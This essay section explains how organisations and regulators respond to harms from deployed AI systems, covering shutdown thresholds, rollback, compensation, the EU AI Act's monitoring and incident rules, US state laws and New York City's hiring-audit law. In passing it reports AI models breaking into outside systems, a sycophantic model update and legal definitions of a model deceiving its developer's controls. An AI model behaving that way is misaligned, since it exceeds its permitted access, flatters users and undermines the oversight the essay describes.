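In 2021 University of Michigan researchers showed that Epic's sepsis model missed most cases. Four years later, more than 100 health organisations were still using that version. Watkins and colleagues observe that an impact assessment does not by itself reduce the harms it identifies, and that even a rigorous one will probably detect harms that nobody remedies. They argue that holding anyone accountable also requires a forum that can demand changes, criteria for judging the impact, and consequences. If the hospital's board only commissions a report, it will learn about the harm, but nobody will have to respond.

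### Deciding how fast to respond

The speed of the response should depend on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

| Finding | Severity | Spread | Can it be undone? | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip agent charges some customers twice | Low | A few customers a week | Yes, with a refund | Refund them and block repeated charges |
| A broken payroll link makes the bank's model refuse good applicants | Moderate | Everyone who applied that afternoon | Mostly, if the bank finds them soon | Stop automatic refusals within the hour |
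| Late transfers rise among patients the hospital's model doesn't flag | High | About five extra cases a month | Often not | Restore the old schedule of rounds today |
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses | High | Possibly thousands of users a day | No | Block the answers at once, then investigate |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, uses reversibility in a similar way. It has four impact levels, from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. A system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before it can operate.

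Someone then has to confirm the finding, starting with dull explanations such as a new form that records late transfers more thoroughly. But the hospital can take temporary measures on weaker evidence than it would need to publish a conclusion. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected fault is real. If it is real, leaving the model on causes *H* extra cases of harm a week. If it isn't, switching the model off gives up the *B* cases a week that the model would have prevented. Switching off is better when

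*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or *q* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If a fault would cause eight cases a week and a sound model prevents two, the hospital should switch the model off once the probability of a fault exceeds 20%. At that point the model is still more likely to be sound than faulty. This calculation treats all cases as equally serious and assumes that the ward can easily return to its old routine. If nurses have lost that routine, switching the model off does more damage and the threshold should be higher.

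### Restricting, rolling back and repairing

Switching a system off isn't always the best response to a real harm. The hospital in the earlier example had 232 late transfers a year with its model and would have had 248 without it. Switching the model off would prevent 64 late transfers among unflagged patients but bring back 80 among flagged ones.

If nurses kept the alarms and went back to checking unflagged patients as often as before, the total could fall to 168 (40 among flagged patients and 128 among the others). The hospital might need more staff for this, because nurses may have needed the time saved on unflagged patients to respond to the alarms. A board that compares only 232 with 248 would miss this option. Watkins and colleagues warn that cost-benefit reasoning can justify small benefits for many people while excusing severe harm to a few. An assessor can counter this by estimating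 the cost of a repair as well as comparing the results with the system on and off.

When an update causes a fault, rolling back is often faster than repairing it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because the previous version still worked. To roll back, a deployer needs the old model along with its instructions, settings and data connections. It should also check that the old version doesn't have a worse fault that the update fixed.

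A provider with many customers also has to deal with copies already in use. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing a system, which keeps further copies off the market, and recalling it, which returns existing copies to the provider, takes them out of service or disables them. If the vendor only withdrew the hospital's model, the copy in the emergency department would keep running.

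### Telling people and compensating them

Repairing the system does nothing for people it has already harmed. Suppose the broken payroll link led the bank to refuse 120 applicants. The bank reruns the same version of its model on their correct incomes and finds that the model would have approved 45 of them. The bank should tell all 120 that it used wrong data to decide their applications, and offer the 45 a new decision.

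Some of the 45 will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. On a three-year loan of $10,000, paying 14% interest instead of 9% costs about $860 more in total. Refunding that difference covers the direct loss, but not other losses, such as a flat the applicant couldn't secure in time.

The hospital's problem is harder because nobody can tell which late transfers the model caused. Of the 192 late transfers among unflagged patients, 128 would have been expected anyway, so the chance that the change in rounds caused any particular one is about a third (64/192). Reviewing the notes may raise or lower that chance for individual patients. If it doesn't, the hospital can either pay nobody, because no patient can show that the change more likely than not caused their late transfer, or pay all 192 a third of the full amount. I think the second is fairer, since the hospital knows that it harmed about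 64 of them.

The last step is to revise the ex-ante assessment, so that the next forecast includes the effect and the next release has to pass a test for it. The AI Act will require something like this of some deployers from December 2, 2027. They will have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment if relevant elements change while the system is in use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

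Findings can also change the law. In May 2026, four months after researchers counted Grok's sexualised images, a European Commission review found that the AI Act's list of banned practices might not cover AI systems that generate such material without consent. Lawmakers added a ban, which has applied since December 2.

### Settling thresholds and authority before launch

If a hospital doesn't define a bad result until after one appears, it will have to do so under pressure. By then it will have paid for the model and may have reassigned staff, and the managers who championed the model will have reason to ask for another month of data. Watkins and colleagues argue that knowing when a project must be altered or abandoned, and how to enforce the change, is crucial to any assessment process.

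The threshold needs a precise measure too, or people may argue over whether the system has crossed it, as METR and Anthropic did over the company's early warning threshold.

Someone also needs the authority to act at any hour when the threshold is crossed. For the hospital, I would let any senior doctor on duty pause the model without asking the vendor, but require a committee that includes patients to approve the restart. This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is reasonable when a needless pause does little harm. If the model prevents 80 late transfers a year among flagged patients, a mistaken two-day pause would lead to about 0.4 extra late transfers on average. Suddenly stopping a system that controls a power grid could itself be dangerous, so the operator might instead plan a gradual handover to human control.

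The power to disable the model is useful only if the hospital can manage without it. Canada's directive requires contingency plans or backup systems at its two highest impact levels. The hospital's equivalent would be a written schedule of rounds, enough nurses to carry it out and a rehearsal once or twice a year. Its contract should also let it disable the model without penalty.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

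The AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out parts of this process. The text below follows Osborne Clarke's consolidated version of the Act, which includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026.

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, to study how it interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of the data, but the duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by the police.

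This is narrower than an ex-post assessment. A provider could show that its model still meets the requirements on accuracy, logging and human oversight without counting the nurses' rounds. But the Act defines the purpose of monitoring more broadly, as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a conscientious provider has reason to look beyond those requirements.

Each provider must have a monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance due by September 2, 2027. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the guidance will include a voluntary template, and the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change will probably also make their plans harder to compare.

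Article 73 covers serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead directly or indirectly to one of four results.

| Result | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
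| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act groups death with serious harm to health but gives them different deadlines, so the table lists them separately. Each deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. It can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The national market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

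During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A vendor that hurriedly retrains a faulty model could destroy the evidence. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version and its settings lets the vendor protect patients quickly without losing it.

The definition covers unforeseen effects, because it depends only on what happened. But it works best for single, visible events. The Act doesn't define "reasonable likelihood", so if a patient dies after a late transfer, it is unclear whether a one-in-three chance that the model was responsible would qualify. The Act also wouldn't require a report about thousands of patients who each waited ten minutes longer for a nurse, unless the delays led to one of the listed results.

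For medical devices, and for certain providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, Article 73 further narrows the duty to reporting breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital's model is a medical device, the vendor would report a death under medical device law instead.

### Whether Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet

Published guides give different start dates for these duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applicable since August 2, 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) lists the obligations on high-risk systems as starting on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It makes no exception for these two articles.

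The first view has a basis in the text. Article 113 makes the Act generally applicable from August 2, 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) points out that the Omnibus left this date unchanged. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter. The original Act had also delayed the classification of AI in products and the "corresponding obligations" until August 2027, but the new wording no longer mentions those obligations.

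But both articles apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until it takes effect, no system has that legal status. Article 72 also obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

Other parts of the Omnibus support this reading. The guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before the first high-risk rules begin, which would make little sense if providers had needed plans since August 2026. The Omnibus's introduction also says that machinery law should contain equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by August 2, 2028, when the relevant high-risk rules begin. The best reading is therefore that the two articles have formally applied since August 2026 but don't yet bind anyone.

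Many systems will remain outside the new obligations even after 2027. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives vendors of exempt systems an incentive to leave a harmful flaw alone if fixing it would require a significant redesign, because the redesign would bring the system under the Act.

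The authorities may not be ready either. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025, a month after the final guidance was due. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not published the final guidance in the summer of 2026, and that only a few countries had notified it of their single point of contact.

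### Incidents involving general-purpose models

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This duty comes from Article 55, according to the Commission's draft incident guidance (European Commission, 2025).

The EU AI Act's incident reporting requirement has had an early test. After OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The definition of a serious incident leaves room for doubt. For example, a model that enters a company's network, copies some files and leaves may not have caused serious harm to property,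 even though regulators would want to know about the intrusion.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The first question suggests that incident reports had not given the Commission a full count.

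### Rules in the United States and Canada

American state laws on advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
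- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would count only if it met the conditions on deception. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires reports of critical safety incidents but allows much less time. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice an incident that the developer missed or failed to report.

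Rules for governments' own systems cover a wider range of effects. Canada's directive requires agencies to monitor the outcomes of automated decisions for unintended results and to publish information on whether a system is meeting its objectives. In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems for adverse impacts, offer people a way to appeal, and stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice in writing.

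| Rule | What triggers a report | How fast | To whom | Does it cover unforeseen effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death or another listed serious harm | 2 to 15 days | A national authority or the AI Office | Yes, if they are grave enough |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Only if they fit the list |
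| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Only if they fit the definition |
| Canada's directive | No specific incident; monitoring is scheduled | No incident deadline | The public, through published results | Yes |
| M-25-21 | No specific incident; monitoring is continuing | No incident deadline | Mainly the agency's own officials | Yes |

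The rules with firm deadlines therefore cover a short list of events, while those that cover unforeseen effects mostly leave an agency to respond to its own findings. The three state laws in Illinois, New York and California apply to large AI developers, so a hospital or bank there would not have to report anything under them.

A short reporting deadline also helps less than it seems to, because the reporting period starts only when somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's staff found in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. If a 72-hour rule had applied, the report could have arrived seven months after the event and still been on time. In the hospital example, checking all 90 unflagged patients a day instead of 30 raised the alarm 17 days earlier, which is more than the difference between California's ordinary deadline and New York's.

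### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some of the best evidence on whether such duties work. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study could not establish that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have interpreted the law narrowly,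 or may be ignoring it.

If 10% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 46% of those employers complied. If half used one, the compliance rate would be 9%. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer, because the law doesn't require an employer to declare that it is exempt.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may really have produced results that even, but the researchers suggest the pattern may arise because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law's unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to work out much of the scheme themselves.

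The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 a New York State Comptroller audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools didn't reach the right place.

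The law relies on complaints, but rejected candidates seldom know that they have something to complain about. Even full compliance would have had a limited effect, because the law doesn't forbid an employer from using a tool that does badly in its audit. It also doesn't require anyone to look for harms other than the gaps it specifies, so an audit could miss that a tool rejects people with disabilities.

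### How much discretion to leave to companies

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst predicted some of these problems in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that regulators can't write detailed instructions for assessing every system, because the companies that build the systems have most of the information and expertise, so the law must leave companies some discretion. They will tend to use it in ways that protect profits and limit liability, and an assessment meant to make them reconsider a harmful design can become a form that their lawyers fill in.

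The same reasoning applies after deployment. A provider that judges whether its own model probably caused a death has a strong interest in finding another cause. It may prefer not to search its logs, because the deadline for reporting a harm starts only once the provider has found it.

Selbst still sees a use for mandates. He separates two aims, changing how companies behave and producing records that regulators and the public can learn from. The second can succeed even if compliance is incomplete, and over time the routine of assessment may also change what engineers consider normal.

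Crash reporting supports the more hopeful part of his argument. Companies that test automated cars had strong reasons to keep minor collisions quiet, but the federal reporting order still produced the records that insurance researchers used to compare Waymo with human drivers. A crash is hard to redefine, and other people usually see it. It is much easier to argue about whether a hiring tool "substantially assists" a decision, and nobody outside the company is likely to notice how it settles the question. The pollution experiment in Gujarat also suggests that regulators can limit discretion by changing who picks and pays the auditors.

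On this evidence, mandates are worth having, but a duty to assess will achieve little if a company can decide, without telling anyone, that the duty doesn't apply. The AI Act handles this better than New York's law. If a provider considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules even though it falls in a listed high-risk area, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation. Regulators will therefore have a list of companies that have claimed the exemption, and can check a random sample without waiting for complaints.
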